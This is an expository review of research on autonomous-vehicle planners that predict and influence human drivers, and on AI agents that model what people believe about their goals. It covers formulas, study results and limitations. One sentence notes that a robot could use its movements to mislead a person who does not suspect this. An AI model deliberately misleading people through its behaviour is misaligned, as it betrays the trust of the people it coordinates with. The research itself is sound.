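The car can reduce p by finding out what kind of driver Walter is. In the second part of Sadigh's method, the planner considers several driving styles θ, each with its own reward function, and uses Bayesian updating to turn its belief b about them into a new belief b′ after each human action. It then adds a bonus to the car's usual reward:

η · [H(b) − H(b′)], where H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log b(θ)

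H is the entropy of the belief, which is highest when all styles are equally likely and 0 when one style is certain. The weight η, which Sadigh chose by experiment, sets how much learning the driver's style counts relative to the car's other goals. The usual reward still penalises collisions while the car is testing a driver.

Suppose Walter is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, and would fail to yield 5% of the time if attentive and 50% if distracted. The overall chance that he won't yield is 27.5%, so the car should wait. The car learns nothing about whether he is attentive by staying in its lane, because either kind of driver keeps going. But if it edges towards Walter's lane, an attentive driver slows down 80% of the time and a distracted one 20%.

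If Walter slows down, the probability that he is attentive rises to 80%, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.72. The risk falls to 14%, so merging is now worth 0.32 on average. If he doesn't slow down, the risk rises to 41% and the car waits. He slows down half the time, so edging over is worth 0.16 on average, minus any loss from the move. This gain doesn't depend on the bonus. A full POMDP would calculate the gain directly, but solving one is intractable here, so the bonus is a rough substitute.

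Mustafa and colleagues' planner has no such bonus, but it still favours actions that make other drivers' behaviour less uncertain, because uncertainty raises the expected cost. It compares fixed sequences of movements, so it doesn't count the benefit of choosing differently after seeing how a driver reacts.

Sadigh modelled distracted drivers by giving less weight to avoiding collisions. An attentive driver in her simulations might slow down when the car edged over, or speed up to keep it out. A reaction therefore shows that the driver has noticed the car, but not necessarily that they will yield. In a later summary, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Sadigh says that the car avoids merging if it senses that the driver is distracted.

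The same method can test what a driver wants. When it was unclear whether a neighbouring driver wanted to enter the car's lane, the car slowed down and moved aside. A driver who wanted to merge then started to move over, which revealed this intention, and finished the merge sooner.

### Letting both drivers react

In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) object to treating the human as a pure follower who accepts the car's planned path and fits her own around it. The human would have to see or exactly predict that path, which is realistic only over very short times. The criticism applies to an earlier method by Sadigh, who is a co-author of the paper.

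Their planner divides the problem into two parts, one of which is a strategic game covering the next five seconds in half-second steps. At each step the car acts, the human responds, and both see the result before the next step. Neither is committed to a path, so the human can also influence what the car does later. To keep the game solvable, even the most detailed version describes the two cars with only four numbers: their distance apart along the road, their relative speed and each car's position across the road. The program works backwards from the last step, calculates how good each situation is for each driver and stores the results in a table.

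A tactical planner then uses a detailed model of the car's movement to plan the next half-second. It maximises

r_0 + r_1 + … + r_M + V

where the r terms are the car's rewards during the plan and V is the strategic value of the situation at its end. V makes the planner prefer positions that will be useful over the next few seconds. In a simulated merge that began with the car behind the human, the tactical planner alone overtook but never merged. With V added, it did both. In an overtaking test, the car first came up close behind the human to get her to move over, and changed lanes itself if she didn't.

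Planning further ahead was not enough by itself. Fisac and colleagues extended the tactical planner's horizon to two seconds but kept the assumption that the human knew the car's plan. When a simulated driver held a steady 24 metres per second, the car braked abruptly and stayed behind her because the planner predicted at every step that she would accelerate.

Fisac and colleagues normally leave out the part of the gradient that runs through the human's response, so the car and the predicted human take turns adjusting their plans to each other. In the example with Walter, this would lead the car to move in 0.5 metres instead of 1. When the researchers included that part of the gradient, the car tried to merge before it had passed the human, and the two collided. This happened in one simulated scenario, so it shows that the danger is real but not how common it is.

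The strategic game also allows for human error, using the same formula as quantal response. In the payoff table for the merge, Walter loses 10 if he fails to yield to a merging car, so he fails with probability 1/(1 + e^(10λ)), where λ is his sensitivity to payoffs. This probability reaches one in six when λ falls to about 0.16, and the car should wait if λ is lower than that. Fisac and colleagues treat λ as the planner's confidence in its model of the human. Their car overtook when λ was 1 and stayed behind when it was below 0.3. These values can't be compared with 0.16, because λ depends on the scale of the payoffs.

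### Building the levels on cautious driving

Random level-0 behaviour is a poor basis for safe driving, so *Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from cautious paths, which assume that the other cars will keep their present speed and direction. The software assigns each car to level 1 or 2 according to how complicated its surroundings are.

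The planner had no collisions in simulations of a junction without traffic lights.

| Planner | Collision rate, four cars | Collision rate, eight cars |
|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower | 18.2% | 47.8% |
| Nash equilibrium | 14.1% | 35.2% |
| Plain tree search | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Level-k with cautious level 0 | 0% | 0% |

Lin and colleagues report ten trials for the four-car test. There were no collisions, but 1.7% of the closest approaches in that test counted as near-collisions, and 3.6% of those with eight cars broke the safety margin.

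They argue that each level inherits the caution of the level below and adds to it. This doesn't follow from best responses alone. If level-0 cars give way, two level-1 cars would both go and crash, like two order-1 drivers on the narrow road. The planner also rejects any action it predicts will lead to a collision, and this rule may prevent many of the crashes. The experiments don't test the cautious level 0 without the rule.

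The rule depends on accurate predictions. Lin and colleagues assume that the planner can see every car's position and speed, and the software controls every car and sets its level. A human driver has no assigned level and might not drive cautiously. Lin and colleagues leave mixed traffic, where human drivers share the road with automated cars, to future work.

### What the planner assumes about the driver

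Sadigh and colleagues assume in their planner that the human driver knows the car's plan, has the learned reward, and responds optimally.

The first assumption is the least realistic. In Sadigh's derivation, the human estimates the car's plan from its movements so far, and the planner then sets this estimate equal to the real plan. Sadigh justifies this by keeping the plan short enough for a person to extrapolate. That is reasonable for a car moving steadily across a lane, but less so for one about to brake or turn back. The car also replans at every step, so even someone who knew its current plan couldn't be sure what it would do a moment later.

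The learned reward describes the one driver whose recordings the researchers used. Considering several driving styles helps only if one of them is close to that of the driver in front of the car. Sadigh's study used just two styles, attentive and distracted.

The planner also makes inconsistent assumptions about people. When it learns the reward, it assumes that they choose imperfectly, but when it plans, it assumes that they will make the best choice every time. Sadigh suggests planning with a range of possible responses as a next step. She also says that the model would work badly against an adversary, who might keep going because the car backs down.

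The planner therefore models how the driver reacts to the car's motion, but it hardly models what she believes about the car. The full game includes her uncertainty about the car's goals, but the simplified version assumes that she knows what the car will do, so she can't misunderstand it or be surprised by it. The driving styles that the planner infers describe her attention and preferences, not her opinion of the car. When the car backs up at an intersection, the planner predicts that she will go because the reward for going has increased, but she may go because she takes the movement as an offer to let her pass.

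This difference matters when the car edges over to test Walter. If he knew the car planned to edge over and then pull back, he would have less reason to slow down, but if he thinks it is merging, he may brake hard or swerve. The planner can't represent his mistake because it assumes he knows the plan. To represent it, the planner would have to treat his estimate of the plan as part of the hidden state, as an I-POMDP does.

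## Evidence from driving

A planner that relies on a driver's reaction has to predict it correctly. Researchers test such predictions against recorded traffic, simulated drivers and real people. Recordings show how people drive around each other, but the recorded drivers can't react to the planner's car, even if it cuts in front of them. Simulated drivers do react, but only as programmed. To find out whether people react as predicted, researchers have to have them drive near the planner's car on the road, or at least in a driving simulator.

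### Level-k models and recorded traffic

Albaba and Yıldız (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, trained simulated highway drivers at levels 1 to 3. Each driver learned by trial and error in traffic made up of drivers one level below it. Level 0 drivers followed a simple rule, roughly to brake when the gap ahead was small or shrinking and to speed up when it was large or growing. Albaba and Yıldız then compared the trained drivers with recordings of 2,168 people on the US-101 highway in California and 1,835 on I-80. For every traffic situation a person had met at least three times, they tested whether that person's choices there could plausibly have come from the model.

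On average, the best version of the model passed this test in 77% of situations on US-101 and 72% on I-80. A model that chose actions at random passed in 34% and 15%. Passing means only that the test didn't rule the model out, which is weak evidence when there are only three observations. When Albaba and Yıldız required at least five observations, the model passed in 73% and 64% of situations, and the random model in 21% and 6%.

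Much of the model's fit depends on how precise its information about nearby traffic is. One version was given only each nearby car's distance (close, medium or far) and whether the car was approaching. It passed the test in 40% of situations on US-101, barely more than random choice did. Random choice is the only baseline. Without a comparison to a driver who just keeps a safe distance, the results can't show that levels of reasoning explain the fit.

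*Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) compared models of drivers' choices, including some simple rules, and one of the simple rules did best. The data were 1,678 encounters between a turning car and an oncoming one, recorded at a busy Canadian intersection and at intersections in Germany. In each encounter, the drivers repeatedly chose whether to wait or proceed. The table shows how often each model matched the drivers' choices.

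| Model | Left turns, Canada | Right turns, Canada | Left turns, Germany | Right turns, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait if waiting is safe enough, otherwise go | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
| Level-k with cost-dependent errors | 34% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| Dynamic level 1 | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Equilibrium, accepting any action that is safe enough | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% |

The dynamic level-1 driver assumes that the other driver follows a simple rule. It uses the moves so far to estimate how much risk the other driver accepts, then responds accordingly. This model matched people more often than the standard level-k model, but less often than the rule in the top row, which involves no reasoning about the other driver's aims. The equilibrium model did well only when it assumed that drivers were extremely tolerant of risk.

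The scoring was stricter for the standard level-k model, which had to give the observed move a probability of at least 50%. Most of the other models scored a match if any assumed degree of caution allowed the move. The simple rule also had an advantage because turning drivers usually have to give way to oncoming traffic. A driver who waits may be obeying the law, or may have worked out that the oncoming driver expects her to wait. We can't tell from the recordings which explanation is right, but they show that a planner can predict most turns without choosing between them.

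The opposite rule, to go if going is safe enough, fits the remaining 8% to 18% of cases, so together the two rules match every recorded encounter. Sarkar and colleagues consider this good evidence that such rules are suitable for level 0, but they don't model what makes a driver switch from one to the other. The rules can therefore describe any decision after the fact, but they can't predict when a driver who would normally wait will go, which is what a planner most needs to know.

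Other researchers have tried to explain such differences by what drivers want. In 2019, Wilko Schwarting and colleagues borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how much weight people give to others' outcomes relative to their own. In their model, a driver maximises

cos φ · (own reward) + sin φ · (other driver's reward)

The angle φ describes how a driver weighs their own reward against another driver's. At 0° the driver is selfish, and at 45° both rewards count equally. Schwarting and colleagues estimated φ from each driver's movements and used these estimates to compute an equilibrium between the drivers. They reported that this reduced errors in predicting human drivers' paths by 25%.

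### Testing a planner on simulated drivers

A simulation provides little evidence about real driving if the simulated people follow the same model that the planner uses to predict them. Suppose the planner assumes that a driver, Walter, yields whenever the car merges, and the simulated Walter does that. Every merge succeeds, and more runs would not reveal that real drivers sometimes keep their speed. Such a test can still show whether the software works and runs fast enough.

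In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) trained a dynamic driver that chooses a level from 1 to 3 every half-second, based on the traffic it can see at that moment. They tested it on a simulated highway entrance whose layout, speeds and gaps came from the I-80 recordings. The other drivers were also simulated, and in mixed traffic they ranged from level 0 to level 3. The table shows the share of runs in which the tested driver crashed.

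| Tested driver | Traffic one level below | Traffic of the same type | Mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.5% | 20.7% | 37.1% |
| Level 2 | 2.3% | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Level 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Dynamic | – | 1.2% | 1.5% |

As on the narrow road, drivers with a fixed level did best when everyone else was exactly one level below them. The dynamic driver did much better with a mixture of levels, which supports the case for adapting to other drivers, although it had trained in the same kind of mixture. Its lower collision rate doesn't justify Köprülü and Yıldız's conclusion that it is more realistic. Each run covered at most about 350 metres, so crashing in 1.5% of runs is more than 10,000 times the US average of two crashes per million miles that Albaba and Yıldız cite. That difference is too large to be explained by merging being harder than ordinary driving.

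A simulation is more informative when the other drivers don't follow the planner's assumptions. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2019) ran their leader-follower drivers against level-k drivers and found that the two types could resolve conflicts. They used traffic rules to decide who leads. The car nearer the intersection goes first, and in a tie the car on the right does. If four cars arrive at once from four roads, each has to yield to the car on its right, so nobody may go. Human drivers also find this deadlock difficult. The rules give both drivers a reason to agree on who leads, but the test doesn't show how people behave when someone ignores the rules.

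### Early tests with people

Sadigh and colleagues tested their 2016 planner on eight people driving in a simulator that showed the road from above. The scenarios involved changing lanes and crossing an intersection, with the participants either attentive or distracted. The researchers concluded that the car could change human driving in the ways it planned.

In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, a review of such tests, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) point out that the 2016 analysis relied mostly on inspecting averaged paths by eye. Its systematic results covered only broad outcomes, such as whether the person yielded. The 2016 study therefore supports the basic idea that a car's movements can influence a driver. But eight participants are too few to give a useful estimate of how often the prediction fails, and they saw the road from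 above, which makes speeds easier to judge than from a driver's seat.

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, tested what happens when the car takes the other driver's goal into account. Their 21 participants also saw the road from above, and drove with a keyboard. The person and the automated car started side by side, and each had to move into the other's lane before the road ended. The car chose a joint plan that maximised

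α · (car's reward) + (1 − α) · (person's reward)

so that α measured its selfishness. The researchers argue that with α = 1 the planner behaves essentially like Sadigh's 2016 planner, as long as the car's reward includes only its own progress and avoiding collisions.

The car failed to reach its lane less often when it was less selfish: in 2.1% of trials at α = 0.6, compared with 6.7% at α = 1. The person also failed less often, in 4.3% of trials compared with 8.3%, and successful merges were significantly faster for the person. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the selfish planner wrongly predicted that people would help it reach its goal, and so had to keep changing its plan. There were only about 54 trials for each value of α, so the differences in failures amount to only a few trials.

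The completely unselfish car (α = 0) gave no weight to which lane it ended up in. It wandered between lanes and missed its own in 52% of trials. Participants rated it the least considerate of all the cars, perhaps because its behaviour made no sense to them.

### The 2025 Delft evaluation

Scarì and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, compared drivers' encounters with an automated car to encounters between human drivers. The automated car used Sadigh and colleagues' planner, with a more realistic model of how the car moves and retuned reward weights. The human encounters made it possible to tell whether drivers disliked the automated car or merging in general.

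Twenty people took part in pairs, driving in linked simulators with virtual-reality headsets that showed the road from inside their cars. One car was on the main road and the other on a ramp. Software controlled both cars' speeds until the merging lane began, so that the starting conditions were the same each time. After ten practice runs, each person drove 40 trials, ten in each combination of position (main road or ramp) and partner (person or automated car).

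Participants believed they were always driving with each other. This kept their opinions about automated cars from affecting the results, and it reflects real traffic, where a driver may not know who or what is driving the other car. The human-driven cars were yellow and blue, and the automated ones were green and grey, so participants could afterwards describe differences between the cars without knowing the reason for them.

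There were three collisions with human partners and eleven with the automated car, or about 1% and 3% of trials. The difference was not statistically significant, and Scarì and colleagues conclude that the automated car merged without significantly increasing the risk. With only 14 collisions, though, the experiment can't rule out a threefold increase. The car on the main road usually stayed ahead, whoever was driving the other car, but the rate at which participants on the ramp merged in front differed significantly between human and automated partners.

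The other measures showed clearer differences. Participants spent significantly longer looking at the automated car, both from the main road and from the ramp. Scarì and colleagues interpret this as a sign of higher workload, assuming that people keep checking a car they find hard to understand. They measured total looking time, so longer encounters could also explain part of the increase.

Participants used buttons on the steering wheel to report continuously how safe they felt. At the moment the merging car crossed the lane marking, they reported feeling safe less often and unsafe more often if the other car was automated. The researchers excluded trials with collisions from this analysis, which removed some of the worst encounters with the automated car.

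Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, and rated the difference 3.75 out of 5 on average. Several found the green and grey cars unpredictable, jerky or aggressive. One wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do". The questionnaire asked directly about colours, which may have encouraged participants to look for differences. The simulator also had no mirrors, and many participants were students or researchers at the university.

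This is good evidence that a planner can complete merges about as successfully as people do and still be unpleasant to meet. It's weaker evidence against predicting people's reactions. The experiment included only one automated planner, so the problem may have been its tuning or its frequent changes of speed. Adding a car that ignores its effect on others would help separate these explanations.

### How people merge with each other

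The Delft researchers had already studied merging without automated cars. In Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, nine pairs of people approached a point where two lanes became one. They saw the road from above and controlled only the accelerator and brake. Neither had the right of way, and the researchers asked both to keep their initial speed but avoid a crash. If neither changed speed, they would always collide. Each pair drove each of 11 combinations of starting position and speed ten times, for 990 trials in all.

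The starting conditions largely decided who went first. In five of the ten combinations that gave one driver an advantage, the same side went first in every trial that didn't end in a collision, whatever the pair. Leaving out a small and statistically uncertain bias towards one side, the fitted probability that the left driver goes first is

1 / (1 + e^(−(1.15h − 3.41v)))

where h is how many metres ahead the left driver would be at the merge point if neither changed speed, and v is how much faster the left driver is going, in metres per second. At equal speeds, a driver who would arrive 4 metres ahead goes first about 99% of the time. If that driver is also 0.8 metres per second faster, the figure falls to 87%. A driver who would arrive level but is 0.8 metres per second faster goes first only about 6% of the time, because the faster driver starts further back.

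Inferring character from recorded traffic, as studies of social value orientation do, can be misleading. A driver who goes before a merging car may look selfish but may have gone first simply because they were already ahead. Siebinga and colleagues think individual preferences help predict who goes first only when neither driver has a clear advantage.

The experiment also showed that drivers adjust to each other intermittently. They typically picked a rate of acceleration or braking, held it for a while, then changed it abruptly. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that people settle on a plan that seems good enough and keep to it until it stops working. A planner that assumes people continuously optimise would get the timing of their reactions wrong. If a car edges over to see how a driver responds and she doesn't react at once, she may not have reconsidered her plan yet.

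Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, turned this idea into a simulation of both drivers. Each driver does the following:

1. Plans a comfortable path close to the desired speed.
2. Uses the other car's position, speed and acceleration to estimate where it might be over the next few seconds.
3. Calculates the probability that the two cars will overlap.
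4. Keeps to the plan unless this risk exceeds a personal threshold, and then makes a new one. The driver also replans if the risk has stayed low for a while, to return to normal driving.

The simulated drivers still optimise when they plan, but they don't solve a game or consider what the other driver wants. Even so, they behaved much like the people in the experiment. They collided in 29 of 990 trials, compared with 28 for the people, and left an average gap of 4.8 metres, compared with 4.5 for the people. They also reproduced the abrupt changes of speed and most of the pattern in who went first. The main exceptions were that speed differences had a weaker effect in the simulation, and that simulated cars came to a complete stop in a few trials, which no person did.

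Explaining these merges therefore doesn't require nested beliefs, but the evidence has limits. The researchers chose ten of the model's parameters by hand and fitted the risk thresholds to the same drivers they compared the model with, so its ability to predict new drivers is still unproven. Each pair also merged 110 times, so each driver had plenty of practice with one partner. Unlike the experiment, real merging also involves steering and rules about who has priority.

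Siebinga and colleagues advise caution about using game theory to predict drivers. One reply is that a planner doesn't need an accurate model of how people think, as long as the model's errors rarely lead the planner to choose the wrong action. Bansal and colleagues gave the modelled person the same simple reward as the car instead of learning one from data, and their planner still worked, which they attribute partly to people's ability to adapt. But people can hide a planner's mistakes by adapting to them. In the Delft evaluation, most merges succeeded, but people spent longer watching the automated car and felt less safe.

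### Whether people take advantage of cautious cars

If drivers learn that automated cars always give way, they may stop giving way to them. Scarì and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed automated cars more closely or accepted smaller gaps in front of them. *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) reports that the findings on gaps depend on what participants were told beforehand. People accepted smaller gaps in two studies that told them how automated cars would behave, while studies that didn't tell them found no difference.

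Mohammad and colleagues tested this with 30 people who had to decide whether to overtake a slow car on a two-lane road while another car approached. In half of the trials, participants believed that the experimenter was driving the oncoming car, but the same software controlled it in every trial. Across 3,438 decisions, this belief did not detectably change how often people overtook. The experiment shows that the belief alone has little effect, but it did not test how people respond when automated cars give way more often than human drivers.

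In some trials, the oncoming car braked for two seconds and then returned to its original speed, to encourage people to overtake. This made no detectable difference either, even with hard braking, although similar signals had worked at intersections. A planner therefore can't assume that a movement that influences drivers in one situation will influence them in another.

The Delft evaluation suggests that people can quickly learn to treat a particular kind of car differently. Of the 13 participants who noticed that colour mattered, five said they took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead. Seven became more cautious, keeping a larger distance or waiting for the other car to act. Participants had only 20 trials with the automated cars and didn't know the cars were automated. On real roads, visible sensors could make a driverless car just as easy to recognise.

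Simulator studies can't show how such habits develop over months of shared traffic. In 2023, Barry Brown and colleagues analysed public videos of automated driving on real roads, but Scarì and colleagues point out that studies of individual encounters don't allow systematic comparisons. A fleet's crash rate isn't a good measure of these habits either, because it also depends on the cars' sensors, speed and routes. It would be more useful to compare operators' records of how drivers responded to each of a car's movements with what the car's software had predicted. Records from the same streets over time could also show whether local drivers were pushing in more often.

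## Planning around what a person believes the AI intends

Planners for self-driving cars mostly predict how other drivers will react to the car's movements, without representing what those drivers think the movements mean. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) directly model what a person believes about an AI's intention, by which they mean the goal the AI is trying to reach.

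In their example, Walter and a robot controlled by an AI have to put out a fire together. They need both a hydrant and an extinguisher, so each has to fetch one. They can't talk, but each can see where the other is going. If the robot assumes that Walter will take the nearest tool, the hydrant, no matter what the robot does, it will make the long trip to the extinguisher. If it expects him to watch where it is going, it can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to him.

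Suppose the robot is 3 steps from the hydrant and 8 from the extinguisher, while Walter is 3 steps from the hydrant and 4 from the extinguisher. If the robot fetches the extinguisher, they have both tools after 8 steps. If it heads for the hydrant, and Walter watches for 2 steps before going to the extinguisher, they have both after 6 steps. But if he goes for the hydrant without looking, the robot turns back after 2 steps and reaches the extinguisher after 2 + 2 + 8 = 12 steps. Heading for the hydrant is faster on average only if Walter is more than two-thirds likely to respond to the robot's move.

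### How a person infers the AI's goal

Yu and colleagues assume that people infer the AI's goal by Bayesian updating. After seeing the AI take actions a_1 to a_t in states s_1 to s_t, a person believes that its goal is g with probability

B(g) ∝ λ(g) · π(a_1 | s_1, g) · … · π(a_t | s_t, g)

Here λ(g) is the probability the person gave to goal g beforehand, and π(a | s, g) is how likely the person thinks an agent with goal g is to take action a in state s. The original formula also includes the probability of each change of state, but this is the same for every goal, so it cancels out.

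Suppose Walter starts out thinking the robot is equally likely to want the hydrant or the extinguisher. He expects a robot going for the hydrant to step towards the hydrant 80% of the time, and a robot going for the extinguisher to do so 20% of the time. One step towards the hydrant makes him 80% sure that the robot wants it, and two steps make him 94% sure. If he expects robots to wander more, so that the figures are 60% and 40%, two steps make him only 69% sure. The robot therefore needs to know both what Walter has seen and how he expects it to move.

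In the standard level-k model, Walter would assume that the robot takes the best route to its goal, but in Yu and colleagues' model he assumes that it moves as people do, with detours and mistakes. They call an agent that moves this way a behavioural level-0 agent, and train a neural network on recorded human play to imitate it. Someone who interprets the AI this way is at level 1, and an AI that plans for such a person is at level 2. A level-1 Walter doesn't suspect that the robot might be choosing its movements for their effect on him, so the robot could also use its movements to mislead him.

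### Legible, predictable and explicable behaviour

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) defines legible motion as motion that lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. In handwriting, the legible version is the clear writing people use when someone else has to read it, and the predictable version is the scrawl a reader would expect to find in their diary.

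A robot's motion is often both legible and predictable when its possible goals are far apart. But Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, found that the two can conflict when a direct route could lead to more than one goal. Robot researchers still distinguish the two, for example in *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026).

The term "explicable" comes from research on planning whole tasks. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) call a plan explicable if it is close to what an observer who knows the goal would expect. This is nearly what Dragan and Srinivasa call "predictable". Chakraborti and colleagues use "predictable" only for a plan that an observer can complete correctly after seeing how it starts.

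For example, if the robot can reach the hydrant by two equally short routes, both are explicable, but Walter can't predict which it will take. Now suppose the robot has an arm sticking out and takes a longer route to avoid hitting a wall. If Walter doesn't know about the arm, the route is inexplicable to him. He may still be able to predict the rest of the route once the robot has set off, if only one way to the hydrant remains.

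Yu and colleagues use "explicable" in yet another sense, for behaviour that reveals the goal.

| What the observer can do | Dragan and Srinivasa | Chakraborti and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the goal from the behaviour | Legible | Legible | Explicable |
| Recognise the behaviour as a normal way to reach a known goal | Predictable | Explicable | – |
| Tell how the AI will continue towards a known goal | – | Predictable | – |

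All these properties depend on the observer. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines a score for each one, calculated from the robot's behaviour and the observer's beliefs about the robot, so that a planner can choose the behaviour with the highest score.

### What a legible detour costs

Suppose a robot's hand has to reach a green cup 40 cm straight ahead, and a red cup stands 30 cm to the left of the green one. The shortest route to the green cup also brings the hand closer to the red one. In Dragan and Srinivasa's model, an observer who has seen the hand move from its start S to a point Q gives each goal G the probability

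P(G | movement so far) ∝ P(G) · e^(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

where V_G is the cost of the cheapest route to G from a given point. The observer therefore compares how much closer the hand has come to each cup. The table assumes even odds at the start and a cost of 1 for every 10 cm.

| Movement so far | Progress towards green | Progress towards red | Probability of green | Full route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
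| 14 cm straight ahead | 14 cm | 10 cm | 59% | 40 cm |
| 14 cm diagonally to the right | 8 cm | 0 cm | 70% | 46 cm |
| 32 cm straight ahead | 32 cm | 19 cm | 78% | 40 cm |
| 32 cm sharply to the right | −2 cm | −17 cm | 81% | 74 cm |

The diagonal movement leaves the hand exactly as far from the red cup as it was at the start, so it would make no sense if the red cup were the goal. It makes the observer noticeably surer of the goal and lengthens the route by 14%. The sharper swing nearly doubles the route and leaves the observer only slightly surer than a straight movement of the same distance would.

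Dragan and Srinivasa's planner looks for the route with the highest average probability of the true goal, giving more weight to the early part. The route swings away from the other object because this raises the score, although they didn't program the planner to exaggerate. With three objects in a row, exaggeration can't help the robot indicate the middle one, because leaning either way suggests one of the others.

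The planner can also exaggerate too much. It models an observer who is certain that the robot is heading for one of the objects, but a real observer may decide that the robot is broken or doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited the cost of the route. They tested seven limits on 297 people, who watched a video of a moving dot and stopped it when they knew the dot's goal. Allowing more exaggeration helped up to a point, then brought no further benefit. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most exaggerated route believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither object.

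The planner also needs a model of what the observer considers a normal route. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how HERB, a two-armed robot, would reach for an object, and each person described a different path. One expected the robot to grasp the object from above, and another thought it would move one joint at a time.

A person who infers a robot's goal sooner doesn't necessarily finish the task sooner. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person gathered the ingredients for that colour. When the cups were close together, people identified the right one in 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion. They didn't finish gathering the ingredients significantly sooner, partly because some looked back at the robot to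 check their guess. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage. All the robot's reaches lasted equally long, so the results exclude any time it would lose by taking a detour.

### Testing a belief-aware AI with people

Yu and colleagues recruited 890 people for their three main experiments, which all used a game on an 8-by-8 grid. The person and the AI each have two possible goals, a star and a triangle. They score if both reach the same shape, but not if they reach different shapes or collide. They move at the same time and can't communicate, though each can see where the other is. A game lasts at most 20 moves.

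In the first experiment, 190 people each played 30 games in which the researchers told them which shape to reach. After training on games from 152 of these people, the neural network correctly predicted 79% of the moves made by others, while a model that assumed people take the shortest route predicted 45%. Part of that difference may arise because the grid often has several equally short routes, so a person could take an efficient step that the shortest-route model didn't predict.

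In the second experiment, 300 people watched four to eight moves and guessed which goal each player was heading for. When the moves came from an AI that took the shortest route or imitated people, the guesses were right only 55% to 60% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Yu and colleagues then trained AIs with a bonus for moves that would help an observer infer their goals. People guessed these AIs' goals correctly significantly more often. They did best when the AI was trained on the assumption that observers expect it to move like a person rather than take the shortest route.

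In the final experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five AIs. Nobody told them which shape to reach, so they had to coordinate by watching.

- The self-play AI had trained with itself.
- The behaviour-aware AI had trained with a simulated person who moves like a human but doesn't respond to the AI's apparent goal.
- The belief-aware AI had trained with a simulated person who infers its goal and responds.
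- Two others, known as FCP and MEP, had trained with a varied population of artificial partners to prepare them for strangers.

The belief-aware AI scored significantly higher than each of the other four. In one layout that Yu and colleagues describe, it moved up early, showing that its goal was the star, and 10 of 12 people went to the star too. In the same layout, the self-play AI moved down without making its goal clear, and only 5 of 13 people ended up at the matching shape. In another layout, most of the AIs waited for the person to commit to a goal, and the belief-aware AI did no better than the self-play AI. These results suggest that the belief-aware AI helps by showing its goal early, when the person can still change course, though the numbers are small and the researchers picked these layouts as illustrations.

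People's moves also support the belief model. It predicted 73% of them in this experiment when it assumed that people respond to the AI's apparent goal, compared with 61% when it assigned them a random goal. A random goal is a weak baseline, though, so this isn't strong evidence that people reason exactly as the model assumes.

### The price of a wrong model

Before the final experiment, Yu and colleagues paired each AI with three kinds of simulated partner in 10,000 random layouts. The table shows the average scores.

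| Simulated partner | Self-play AI | FCP | MEP | Behaviour-aware AI | Belief-aware AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays like the self-play AI | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Moves like a person, ignores the AI's goal | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Moves like a person, infers the AI's goal | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The belief-aware AI does 0.11 better than the behaviour-aware one when its partner infers its goal, and 0.06 worse when its partner ignores the goal. With a mix of these partners, it does better on average if more than about a third of them infer the goal (0.06 / (0.11 + 0.06)). The researchers left out layouts where a player's two goals were close together, because these give a partner little chance to adjust, so the gain might be smaller in an unfiltered set.

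Yu and colleagues also tested a simpler game, in which two players moved through separate 6-by-6 grids and had to reach the same shape. The balance of gains and losses was very different in this game. The belief-aware AI gained only 0.05 with partners who inferred its goal and lost 0.30 with those who didn't, so about 85% of partners would have to infer its goal for it to break even.

It still did significantly better than the behaviour-aware AI when 300 people played that game. If each person behaved like one of the two simulated partners, the great majority must have been responding to the AI's goal. Real people may behave like neither, but this is better evidence that people respond to the AI's goal than the result from the larger grid, which could have occurred if only a third of them did.

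### Noisy inferences and a fixed model

People's guesses about an AI's goal are hard to predict. In another test on a small grid, 200 people watched a single player and guessed which of two goals it had. They were right 59% of the time. Yu and colleagues' belief model matched 58% of their answers, compared with 50% for the standard level-1 model. But an AI knows its own goal, and an AI that assumed people always guessed correctly would have matched 59% of their answers. The belief model therefore seems more useful for finding movements that people will understand than for working out what they concluded from an arbitrary series of moves.

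The grid worlds also make the problem easier than it usually is. The person can see everything the AI does and knows that it has only two possible goals. Yu and colleagues suggest testing the method with physical robots, whose goals could be harder to list in advance.

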